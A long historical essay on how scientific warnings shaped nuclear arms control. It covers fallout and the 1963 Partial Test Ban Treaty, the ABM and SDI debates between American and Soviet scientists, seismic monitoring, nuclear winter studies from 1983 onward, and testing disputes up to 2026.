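By November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. Each had promised to stop, but they had not signed a treaty. Talks on one soon ran into difficulty when new American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The United States therefore wanted more inspections, which the Soviet Union regarded as spying.

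The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and exploded 31 bombs in 90 days, according to the blog post *JFK Announced Nuclear Test Ban Agreement 52 Years Ago Tonight* (JFK+50, 2015). The United States followed within weeks. In 1961 and 1962 the two countries carried out 176 tests with a combined yield of 264 megatons, nearly two-thirds of the total yield of all the atmospheric tests that they and Britain ever conducted. These tests came three years after the warnings of Sakharov, Pauling and the UN committee.

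The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Khrushchev then offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Americans wanted at least seven. According to an official history in the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), the United States thought that seismic signals alone could not identify a significant number of underground events, while the Soviet Union claimed that each side's own instruments were enough.

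Negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's borders, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow in July 1963, and the talks took only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on 5 August. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

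Sakharov had urged his government to accept just such a compromise, and von Hippel writes that this time the leadership listened. But the evidence is Sakharov's own memoirs, and the idea was not new. Eisenhower had suggested an atmospheric ban in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one in September 1961 and again in August 1962. Sakharov may have helped revive the proposal in Moscow, but Khrushchev already knew about it.

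### How much of this did fallout cause?

Fallout probably explains why Western leaders kept proposing an atmospheric ban. When Kennedy and Macmillan proposed one in 1961, during Soviet nuclear tests, they gave the growing danger of atmospheric pollution as a reason. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Kennedy spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood. A speech written to win over voters and senators is fairly weak evidence of motive, but the earlier proposal makes the motive more believable.

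Khrushchev's acceptance is harder to explain in this way. He had turned down an atmospheric ban in 1961 and 1962, when the science of fallout was much the same, but agreed to one in July 1963. In between, the Cuban crisis had occurred and Soviet relations with China had deteriorated. Talks with a Chinese delegation in Moscow failed that same July. Khrushchev therefore had less to lose from an agreement with Washington than he would have had a few years earlier, when he still hoped to keep Beijing on his side.

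Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was also a motive, especially for the Americans. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that US officials had linked a test ban to this aim since the 1950s. Kennedy worried particularly about a Chinese bomb and told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would help prevent one, but Khrushchev showed no interest. If this was a main purpose of the treaty, it largely failed, because neither France nor China signed. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

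The terms of the treaty do not show which motive mattered most, because a ban designed to stop fallout and one designed to avoid inspections would both cover the atmosphere and leave out underground tests. The order of events is more informative. Governments had mostly discussed nuclear tests as part of general disarmament until the Bravo test, after which a test ban became an aim in itself. Without the alarm over fallout, Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have wanted some agreement after the Cuban missile crisis, but they might well have chosen another subject.

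### Testing goes underground

The treaty belongs at step 4 on the scale, since each side gave up atmospheric tests on condition that the other did. Neither side gave up much or risked much, because each could still develop most of its weapons underground and would find radioactive debris in the air if its rival cheated. A complete ban would have required both sides to give up more and would have been harder to verify.

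Kennedy acknowledged that the treaty "will not reduce the need for arms or allies", and to win the Senate's support he promised to continue testing underground. The National Security Archive argues that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons, because it made underground tests routine. About three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place underground. Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders even after 1963. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (National Security Archive, 2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" by which Washington and Moscow avoided accusing each other in public.

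The warning therefore had a large effect on pollution and much less on the arms race. In 1961 and 1962 the superpowers exploded an average of 132 megatons a year in the atmosphere. On Sakharov's assumptions, each further year at that rate would eventually have harmed about 1.3 million people. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain have tested no nuclear weapons in the atmosphere since 1962, and France and China added only another 31 megatons before they stopped in 1974 and 1980. Burr and Montford, in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, suggest that we can see the treaty as a major success for global public health.

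### Nuclear testing in 2026

A treaty against all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, did not come until 1996, ten years after American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. By 24 September 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It is not in force because all 44 states on a special list must ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its own in 2023. Most countries have nevertheless observed a moratorium on testing. The United States last tested in 1992, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested this century, most recently in 2017.

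This moratorium is now in some danger. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would test its weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret underground test on 22 June 2020, which China denies.

The evidence is inconclusive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the treaty organisation's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the size the Geneva experts had in mind in 1958, but these events were far smaller. The Norwegian seismologists at NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. A state can also muffle an explosion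 by setting it off in a large cavity. In hard rock, this reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so 200 tonnes would look like 5 to 10. Inspectors could help settle such cases, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force.

By August 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, was arguing that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). He had earlier ruled out resuming atmospheric tests, according to AP's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, so his plans would not breach the 1963 treaty. Russia's envoy in Vienna said in November that Moscow would respond if the United States or anyone else resumed testing (RT's *Ульянов*, 2026).

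There has also been a little movement towards verification. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), which runs the American nuclear weapons programme, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. A week later, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that Chinese officials had proposed reciprocal visits earlier in the year, and that the two sides had discussed including American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents.

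## Missile defence and private talks between Soviet and American scientists

When Leo Szilard wanted to write to Stalin about the bomb, American and Soviet scientists had almost no way to discuss weapons with each other. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957, gave them one. A 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein inspired the conferences, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first. Scientists attended as private individuals, but many knew people in their governments. In the 1960s they began to debate whether to build defences against nuclear missiles.

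### The case against defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors at them. Many American scientists who had studied such systems came to think that they would speed up the arms race and make war more likely.

Their argument starts with cost. A missile can carry light decoys, which travel through space as fast as a warhead, and the defender has to shoot at any decoy it cannot tell from a warhead. In a made-up example, 100 missiles each release one warhead and nine decoys. The defender then needs 1,000 interceptors to be sure of stopping all 100 warheads, even if none misses. The attacker could also put several warheads on each missile. As long as an extra warhead or decoy costs less than the interceptor needed to stop it, the attacker can offset any defence for less than the defender paid.

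In practice the attacker would probably do more than that. Nobody can know in advance how well a rival's defence will work, so cautious planners assume it will work well and add enough warheads to get through. If the defence then works badly, the defender faces a larger attack than if it had built nothing.

A state with missile defences could also be tempted to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and can intercept 150. The defence would hardly matter against a full attack, since 850 warheads would get through. But a state that struck first and destroyed 900 of its rival's warheads on the ground would face only 100 in return, and could intercept them all. In a crisis, each side would know that the other could gain this advantage by striking first.

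### Persuading Moscow

American scientists presented the argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty to limit ABM systems. According to von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, later helped persuade their government.

This took time. Rani reports in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans. Jeremy Stone, a young American arms-control researcher, recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995* that the Russians denounced the first paper he presented to them. He and his wife then paid for yearly trips to the Soviet Union from 1966 to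 1970 so that he could lecture and present his work.

Soviet leaders also heard the argument from the American government. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and had his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, make the case over lunch. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that Kosygin blamed offensive weapons for the tension in the world. It also records that he was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had said that offence was cheaper than defence, which Kosygin saw as a commercial approach to the problem. The Soviet Union had already started building a defence around Moscow, and PIR Center (2021) sums up Soviet thinking as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral". According to a document from the National Security Archive (1967), a Soviet diplomat told an American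 that August that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately instead of in front of so many people.

The argument had not fully prevailed in Washington either. A Defense Science Board task force thought that the United States needed an ABM system of its own (*Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense*, 1966). The task force also reported that the United States was speeding up work on penetration aids, such as decoys, in response to the Soviet defences, which confirms part of the critics' case.

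Scientists had access to President Johnson. Four past and present presidential science advisers attended a meeting in January 1967 at which he discussed ABMs (White House, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, 1967). Yet in September McNamara explained why a defence against Soviet missiles made no sense, then announced a "thin" defence, mainly against China. In a paper written for a 2001 meeting and available on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the physicist Richard Garwin attributes the decision to Johnson's fear that the Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of failing to protect the country.

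The best evidence of what the scientists said to each other is the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, a record of three days of private talks in Moscow in December 1967. The Americans included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, and the Soviets included Artsimovich and Millionshchikov. George Rathjens told the Soviets that new American missiles with multiple warheads were a response to Soviet missile defences, and perhaps an overreaction. In reply, the Soviet participant Alexander Shchukin repeated at length that improving defences was perfectly moral. His colleague Anatoly Blagonravov doubted that defences led to better offensive missiles, but conceded that they could affect the number.

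So the Soviet scientists were at most half persuaded more than three years after the conversations that von Hippel describes. They liked the Americans' new willingness to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, and several of them called it an advance. Discussion of the Vietnam War took up the whole second day and part of the third.

In March 1968 Garwin and another physicist, Hans Bethe, took the argument to the public in *Scientific American*, describing how even a modest attacker could get past the thin system. Bethe later testified to a Senate subcommittee. Time's *The ABM* reports that he accepted short-range interceptors to protect American missile silos. This was consistent with his argument, because a state whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to fire them early.

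### Did the talks produce the ABM Treaty?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an agreement on offensive missiles, the combined approach that Kosygin had asked for. The treaty banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two defence sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. Two years later the countries reduced the limit to one site each.

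Under the treaty, each side accepted limits on condition that the other did the same, which is step 4 on the scale. It is less clear whether the scientists caused this. Their argument came first, and it must have reached the Soviet government, since officials attended the Moscow talks. But Soviet leaders had also heard it from McNamara, and they wanted an arms agreement for its own sake. Hardly any record survives of what scientists told them directly.

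Technical failure is the strongest rival explanation. Rani considers two accounts about equally likely. In one, Soviet advisers had already concluded that ABMs would not work, so their leaders gave up little and would have signed anyway. In the other, some optimism about the technology remained in Moscow, and the scientists' argument was needed to overcome it. Evangelista takes the second view. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) write only that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly.

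The United States seems to have given up little by signing the treaty. It finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months. The treaty did not stop the arms race. The Soviet stock of warheads kept growing quickly, and Rani doubts that it would have grown much faster without the treaty.

### Star Wars and the Committee of Soviet Scientists

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", was a research programme on lasers and other weapons, some of them in orbit, that might destroy missiles in flight. A new group in Moscow, the Committee of Soviet Scientists, wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether American scientists had changed their minds about missile defence. Stone, by then the federation's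 executive director, replied that the federation had not, and went to Moscow that November with three colleagues. One of their hosts, Sergei Kapitsa, had just discussed nuclear winter on American television.

Frank von Hippel, the federation's chairman, was another of the visitors, and much later he recalculated Sakharov's estimate of fallout victims. Much of what we know about these contacts comes from his own account, *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013), and he had a stake in the story. He is fairly candid about this, writing that he knew the Soviet reformers were using him to provide foreign support for their proposals.

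The committee's chairman, Evgeny Velikhov, was a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy. He also advised Mikhail Gorbachev, which the Americans learned only after Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In 1984 two of Velikhov's deputies, Roald Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, led a study that recommended an "asymmetric response" to SDI. They argued that the Soviet Union should not build its own version because countermeasures would work better and cost much less. This was the American argument of the 1960s, now made to a Soviet government deciding how to respond to another country's defence. In September 1985 Gorbachev told *Time* magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy", a view von Hippel credits to Velikhov and Sagdeev.

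Soviet archives make the scientists look less influential, at least at first. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who worked on the defence industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. They show that on 15 July 1985, less than two months before the *Time* interview appeared, the Soviet leadership had approved a large research programme to match SDI. Velikhov had chaired an official commission that found prototype laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, but the defence industry still got its programme. Much of it consisted of older projects under new names, and Podvig thinks the industry used SDI mainly to secure money for them.

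### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Velikhov had more success with nuclear testing. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan refused, but Gorbachev extended the halt until February 1987. This was step 5 on the scale, restraint without the rival's agreement, though a mild case because he could resume testing at any time. American officials said that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and did not need more for a while. They also argued that nobody could verify a test ban.

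That October Velikhov met von Hippel in Copenhagen, at a conference for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, and suggested that a private organisation might check that the Soviets were observing their halt in nuclear testing. Von Hippel found three candidates. The American government would not let the US Geological Survey take part, and an international group of parliamentarians could not go ahead unless the United States joined the halt. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, which raised $1 million from foundations. By July 1986 its seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site.

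Gorbachev took the project to the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, where hardliners strongly objected to letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities when the Americans had offered nothing in return. Afterwards Gorbachev suggested to Velikhov that they drop it. *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) reports that Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Von Hippel heard this account from Velikhov himself, whom it flatters.

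The first recordings showed earthquakes and no tests. A better demonstration of what seismology could do came from an older recording, which von Hippel showed to Gorbachev that month. Opponents of a test ban had argued that a state could hide a test behind an earthquake. In September 1979, instruments in Norway had recorded an earthquake near the Aleutian Islands at almost the same moment as an explosion of about half a kiloton at the Kazakh test site, 4,000 kilometres from the instruments. Between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations per second, only the earthquake was visible. Between 3.2 and 5.2, the earthquake's signal was much weaker and the explosion stood out. (Von Hippel calls it a chemical explosion in one account and a nuclear test in the other.)

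The project's main achievement was political. Disagreement over a few inspections a year had blocked a complete test ban in the early 1960s, but now the Soviet Union was accepting American instruments on its soil. The House of Representatives called for a joint one-year halt to testing if the Soviets allowed on-site inspections. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, resisted, and Congress did not force an end to regular American testing until 1992. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the seismometers can be only part of the reason for that decision.

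### Untying the package

In 1986 the Soviet Union was offering deep cuts in nuclear missiles, but only if the United States accepted limits on SDI. Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a very large agreement at a summit in Reykjavik that October, but it failed because Reagan would not accept the limits. Within five months Gorbachev had decided to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately.

| Date | Event |
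|---|---|
| 14 October 1986 | Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asks for faster work on countermeasures to SDI |
| 30 October | Politburo notes show Gorbachev largely accepting Reagan's terms for SDI research |
| 11 February 1987 | Sakharov, just back from internal exile, discusses SDI with Stone and von Hippel in his Moscow flat |
| 14 February | Sakharov tells an international scientists' forum that SDI will collapse and that Moscow should agree to cuts regardless |
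| 25 February | Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, urges Gorbachev to separate the two issues |
| 28 February | Gorbachev announces that he will do so for medium-range missiles |
| July | Military planners present a full programme of countermeasures |
| December | Gorbachev and Reagan sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |

We have unusually good evidence that the scientists' advice reached Gorbachev. The KGB had bugged Sakharov's flat, and its chief sent Gorbachev a transcript in which Stone recommends ignoring SDI and Sakharov agrees. Somebody, presumably Gorbachev, underlined parts of it. But von Hippel says the underlined parts were mostly facts about the balance of forces, which would suggest that the reader wanted information more than persuasion.

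Gorbachev was also hearing the same advice from people who were not scientists. Kissinger and other American visitors had told the Soviet chief of staff that the package made progress impossible, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). The October notes, also published by the Archive, show that Gorbachev had begun to shift before Sakharov was free to speak in Moscow. When Gorbachev proposed to the Politburo to "untie the package", he cited the impression it would make on public opinion abroad, according to a record from the Archive. He may have chosen that argument because his colleagues would accept it.

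Congress also made SDI look less threatening by 1987. It had restricted the programme to research and development and rejected Reagan's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty more loosely. But scientists had helped to make Congress sceptical. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), for example, had argued in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* that SDI was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would set off a major expansion of the arms race.

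Podvig finds little support for the popular explanation that SDI forced Gorbachev to give in because he could not afford to compete. Most of the Soviet response existed only on paper, and the rest added little to military spending. Podvig gives more weight to countermeasures such as decoys, faster-burning engines and missiles that rotated to spread a laser's heat. These were fairly cheap and used mostly proven technology, and he thinks they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions. The complete programme was not ready until July, too late to have caused the February announcement, but work on it had been under way since the autumn.

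The scientists therefore probably helped convince Gorbachev that he could safely ignore SDI, although others did too, and he had political reasons for acting when he did. In terms of the rival navies example, they had shown that the alga hides submarines badly. The INF Treaty, which eliminated more than 2,600 missiles, is another case of step 4.

### After the ABM Treaty

SDI never produced a nationwide missile defence. Garwin writes that it collapsed when the military asked for a system to stop only some of 300 attacking warheads, rather than the full Soviet force of 6,000, and received a cost estimate of $75 billion.

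The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build a defence against small attacks, mainly from North Korea and Iran. In February 2004, Russia again tested one of the Soviet countermeasures from 1987, a warhead that glides through the atmosphere to avoid interceptors. Podvig notes that Russia presented it as part of its answer to the American plans.

In May 2025 President Trump announced a much larger system, the Golden Dome, meant to protect the whole United States, including against Russian and Chinese missiles. The plan includes interceptors in orbit. Trump said the system would cost about $175 billion and be working before his term ends in January 2029.

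## Nuclear winter: the finding and its publication

In 1983, the year Reagan announced SDI, American and Soviet scientists warned of a danger that no missile defence could stop. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests across the Northern Hemisphere and perhaps beyond. Winds would carry the smoke back over the attacker, so a state that destroyed its enemy might starve even if no warhead landed on its own soil. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists now call this "self-assured destruction". Such a warning could in principle restrain a state without any agreement with its rival, because the state's own weapons would harm it.

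### From burning cities to failed harvests

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) divides the process into a chain of steps, and the result depends on each. The first is the choice of targets. A strike on a missile silo in open country raises plenty of dust but produces little smoke, while a city is full of wood, plastic, asphalt and oil. Heat from the fireball ignites these materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires. If enough fuel burns at once in light winds, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which air rushes in from all sides and rises in the middle.

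The most important part of the smoke is soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly but lets most of the Earth's own heat escape to space, the reverse of the greenhouse effect. Rain and other processes normally clear soot from the troposphere, the lower layer of air where weather happens, within a week or two. But soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, which begins at about 13 kilometres in northern mid-latitudes and has almost no rain. Soot can reach the stratosphere even if the fire lifts it only part of the way, because sunlight heats the dark particles and the warm air around them keeps rising. Winds then spread the soot around the globe.

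With less sunlight, the land cools within days and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls, and crops suffer from cold, darkness and drought. Even a small cooling can do damage. The eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora in 1815 probably lowered the average temperature of the Northern Hemisphere by less than 1°C, but snow fell in New England the following June.

The table shows how much soot it takes to dim sunlight. In *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review in the magazine *Physics Today*, Levi and Rothman put the absorption of smoke at 2 to 5 square metres per gram, so a gram blocks as much light as an opaque sheet of that area. The table uses the upper figure and assumes the soot is spread evenly over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres. Optical depth measures how strongly a layer dims a beam of light, and each unit cuts the beam to about 37 percent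 of its previous strength.

| | 150 million tonnes of soot | 5 million tonnes of soot |
|---|---|---|
| Soot above each square metre | 0.29 grams | 0.01 grams |
| Optical depth (× 5) | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Direct overhead light that gets through | 23% | 95% |

The answer depends heavily on the absorption figure. At 2 square metres per gram, the larger amount of smoke would let through 56 percent of the light. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) gives a figure of 6.2 for pure smoke, and at that value the same amount would let through 16 percent.

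The calculation also leaves out a lot. The sun is rarely overhead, and when it is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light passes through twice as much soot, so only 5 percent gets through. Soot also scatters light, and some of that light reaches the ground. The soot would be patchy at first and thickest over the north, and rain would remove some of it. Most importantly, the calculation doesn't give a temperature, which requires a climate model.

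### The calculations of 1982 and 1983

Scientists had studied dust and ozone loss from nuclear explosions for years before anyone made a serious estimate of the smoke. Paul Crutzen, of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in West Germany, and John Birks, of the University of Colorado, made one in 1982 for a special issue of the Swedish journal *Ambio*. They assumed that a war would burn a million square kilometres of forest, and suggested that cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke. In a passage reproduced on AZ Quotes, they estimated that noon sunlight at the ground would fall by at least half and possibly more than a hundredfold. They did not calculate the effect on temperatures.

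An American team of Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan did that the next year. Their initials gave the study its nickname, TTAPS. Some of them had come to the subject by studying Mars. The spacecraft Mariner 9 arrived there in 1971 during a planet-wide dust storm, and its instruments showed that the dusty air was warm and the ground beneath unusually cold. Sagan, Pollack and Toon used what they had learned to calculate the cooling after large volcanic eruptions on Earth, and their results agreed well with measurements. They were already working with Turco on dust from nuclear explosions when Crutzen and Birks drew attention to smoke.

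The team's main case, or baseline, was a war of 5,000 megatons and 10,400 explosions, with a fifth of the explosive power aimed at cities and industry. To estimate the smoke, they multiplied four quantities, which Levi and Rothman set out:

| | Area burned (km²) | Fuel burned (kg per m²) | Share that becomes smoke | Share left after rain | Smoke (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | 500,000 | 5 | 3.2% | 100% | 81 |
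| City centres | 12,000 | 100 | 2.3% | 50% | 14 |
| Outer cities | 228,000 | 15 | 4.5% | 75% | 115 |

Smouldering fires raised the total from 210 million to about 225 million tonnes of smoke. More than half of it came from outer cities, where the assumed burned area was very large. Levi and Rothman calculated that burning that much would require spreading the warheads over virtually every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed countries. When they combined what they considered plausible ranges for each quantity, the total ranged from 4 million to 318 million tonnes, so the smoke might be too little to matter much or more than enough for a nuclear winter.

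The TTAPS climate model was one-dimensional. It followed a single column of air over a planet without oceans, so it could calculate how light and heat moved up and down but not how winds carried smoke and warmth sideways. *Nuclear winter* (1983), the team's paper in *Science*, reports that in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, average light could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. The paper estimates that oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent in the middle of continents and 70 percent near coasts. A drop of 35°C would then become about 25°C inland and 10°C near the coast, still enough to kill a summer crop.

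An obvious objection was that the superpowers had already exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere without any such cooling. Sagan answered that those tests were spread over years and took place over desert, tundra and coral atolls, where there was little to burn.

In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the first three-dimensional simulation, also in 1983. It divided the atmosphere into two layers of very large boxes, each 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude, and used the same average sunlight all year. With about 150 million tonnes of smoke, land temperatures fell far below freezing, and the heated air formed a new circulation that carried smoke around the globe. The Soviet model included the winds and ocean that the American one lacked. But neither team had simulated the fires, so their agreement supported the claim that this much smoke would chill the Earth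 but did little to show that a war would produce it.

### Magazine first, journal later

The TTAPS team showed its results to other scientists before telling the public. Almost 100 scientists discussed them at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 22 to 26 April 1983, and about 40 biologists considered the consequences for living things. The public announcement came at a televised conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November. Sagan also described the findings in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. The paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, more than seven weeks after the Washington conference opened.

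In his *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) told readers that inland temperatures would drop to −25°C and stay below freezing for months, even after a summer war. That temperature was the cold end of the range in the *Science* abstract. He wrote that there seemed to be "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". He admitted that the team might have missed something that would make the effects milder, but he thought further unpleasant surprises were more likely, because scientists had previously underestimated fallout and overlooked ozone loss.

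Sagan (1983) wrote a longer article for policymakers, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, in *Foreign Affairs*. He was more open there about the weaknesses of the one-dimensional model. He reported preliminary estimates that winds might reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by some 30 percent, but left out this correction to provide "a small margin of safety". The article's best-known idea was a threshold, "very roughly around 500 to 2,000 warheads", above which a war could set off the climatic catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union had close to 50,000 warheads between them, so getting below the threshold would have meant giving up at least 96 percent of them.

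The threshold relied partly on a scenario in which 1,000 small bombs with a total yield of 100 megatons burned only city centres, yet the Earth cooled almost as sharply as in the 5,000-megaton war. Levi and Rothman found that the team had changed its assumptions for this case. It had doubled both the amount of fuel in city centres and the share of each city that the centre occupied, and more than doubled the smoke that reached the atmosphere from each tonne of fuel. Together these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke as the baseline assumptions would have. The bombs would also have had to hit the centres of about 1,000 cities with a combined population of more than 500 million. Real war plans concentrated warheads much more heavily, with perhaps 60 aimed at Moscow alone.

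Stating the threshold in warheads was useful because negotiators could count them. But the climate responds to smoke, and a thousand warheads on missile silos would produce far less of it than a thousand on cities. Sagan knew this and gave separate rough thresholds of a few hundred explosions over cities and 2,000 to 3,000 large ones at ground level. He also wrote that the threshold applied only to roughly the existing mix of yields, but these conditions were harder to remember than the single range.

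The team had reasonable grounds for going to the public first. They believed that the finding concerned everyone alive, and that governments had been planning for nuclear war without knowing one of its main effects. Colleagues had already spent five days examining the work, and *Parade* reached people who did not read *Science*. Sagan had also consulted likely critics, since he thanked Edward Teller among those who had discussed or reviewed the *Foreign Affairs* article. However, waiting seven weeks would have done little harm unless a war had broken out in the meantime.

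But outside scientists heard the conclusions before they could check the published method, and the most alarming version reached the public first. Any later correction was therefore likely to look like a retreat. Critics also attacked the publicity. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account in a libertarian magazine, quotes one of those involved as saying that the American invasion of Grenada had helped attract coverage, because reporters there soon ran out of news under press restrictions and had to "write about something else".

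Sagan's policy advice probably did more harm to the warning's credibility than the order of publication did. He was asking for drastic disarmament while presenting the evidence for it, and according to Scouras and colleagues, some people saw nuclear winter as just another tool in his campaign against nuclear weapons. Teller called him a "propagandizer", though Teller's scientific argument was that nobody knew enough to predict the effect, not that cooling was impossible. Publishing in *Science* first would not have answered either complaint, but it would have deprived critics of an easy point about procedure, which may have mattered to undecided officials.

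### Nuclear autumn and the Kuwaiti oil fires

Over the next few years, climate modellers added oceans, seasons and moving smoke to their models, and many of their results were milder than those of 1983. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used the phrase "nuclear autumn", which many people in policy circles took to mean that nuclear winter had been disproved. But as Robock and colleagues point out, Thompson and Schneider had made clear that the consequences would still be large. A 10°C drop in July could destroy a harvest without bringing winter temperatures.

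Other improvements made the outlook worse. In one simulation of a July war, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it above the rain. After three weeks, ten times as much smoke remained as when the modellers left out this heating. For a January war, the difference was only threefold. In a simulation at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, the land under the smoke cooled by as much as 30 to 35°C in July. With a tenth as much smoke, only a few places cooled, and by a few degrees. Models from the early 1990s still predicted average temperature drops of 10 to 20°C over land after a large war.

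A partial test came in early 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the ground around the Persian Gulf, but little of it reached the stratosphere and the harvests were not damaged. Critics have cited Sagan's failed forecast against nuclear winter ever since. The fires are fair evidence that even very black smoke does not always rise into the stratosphere. But burning wells scattered across a desert are a poor model of a burning city, where a single fire can cover many square kilometres and produce a much stronger column of hot air.

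Forest fires have since provided evidence on the other side. A 2019 paper in *Science* by Pengfei Yu, Toon and others found that black carbon had lifted wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere, where it formed a persistent plume. The main scientific dispute is still whether smoke from a bombed city would rise in the same way, and how much of it would.

### The revival of 2007

Research almost stopped after the Cold War. It resumed in 2007, when some of the same scientists asked what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They estimated that the war would produce 5 million tonnes of soot. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock 2007) used a climate model that had reproduced the behaviour of volcanic particles well. It found an average global cooling of about 1.25°C that lasted for years, and 10 percent less rain and snow.

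Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov, who had worked on the first Soviet simulation, then used the same model to simulate a war between the United States and Russia. With 150 million tonnes of smoke, the simulated world cooled by 7 to 8°C for several years and was still 4°C colder after a decade. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder at the depth of the last ice age. Minimum temperatures in Ukraine stayed below freezing for more than two years. The effects lasted much longer than in the 1980s simulations because the new model extended 80 kilometres up, so smoke could rise far higher than the older models allowed. The mass of smoke took 4.6 years to fall to 37 percent of its original value, compared with one year for the particles from a typical volcanic eruption.

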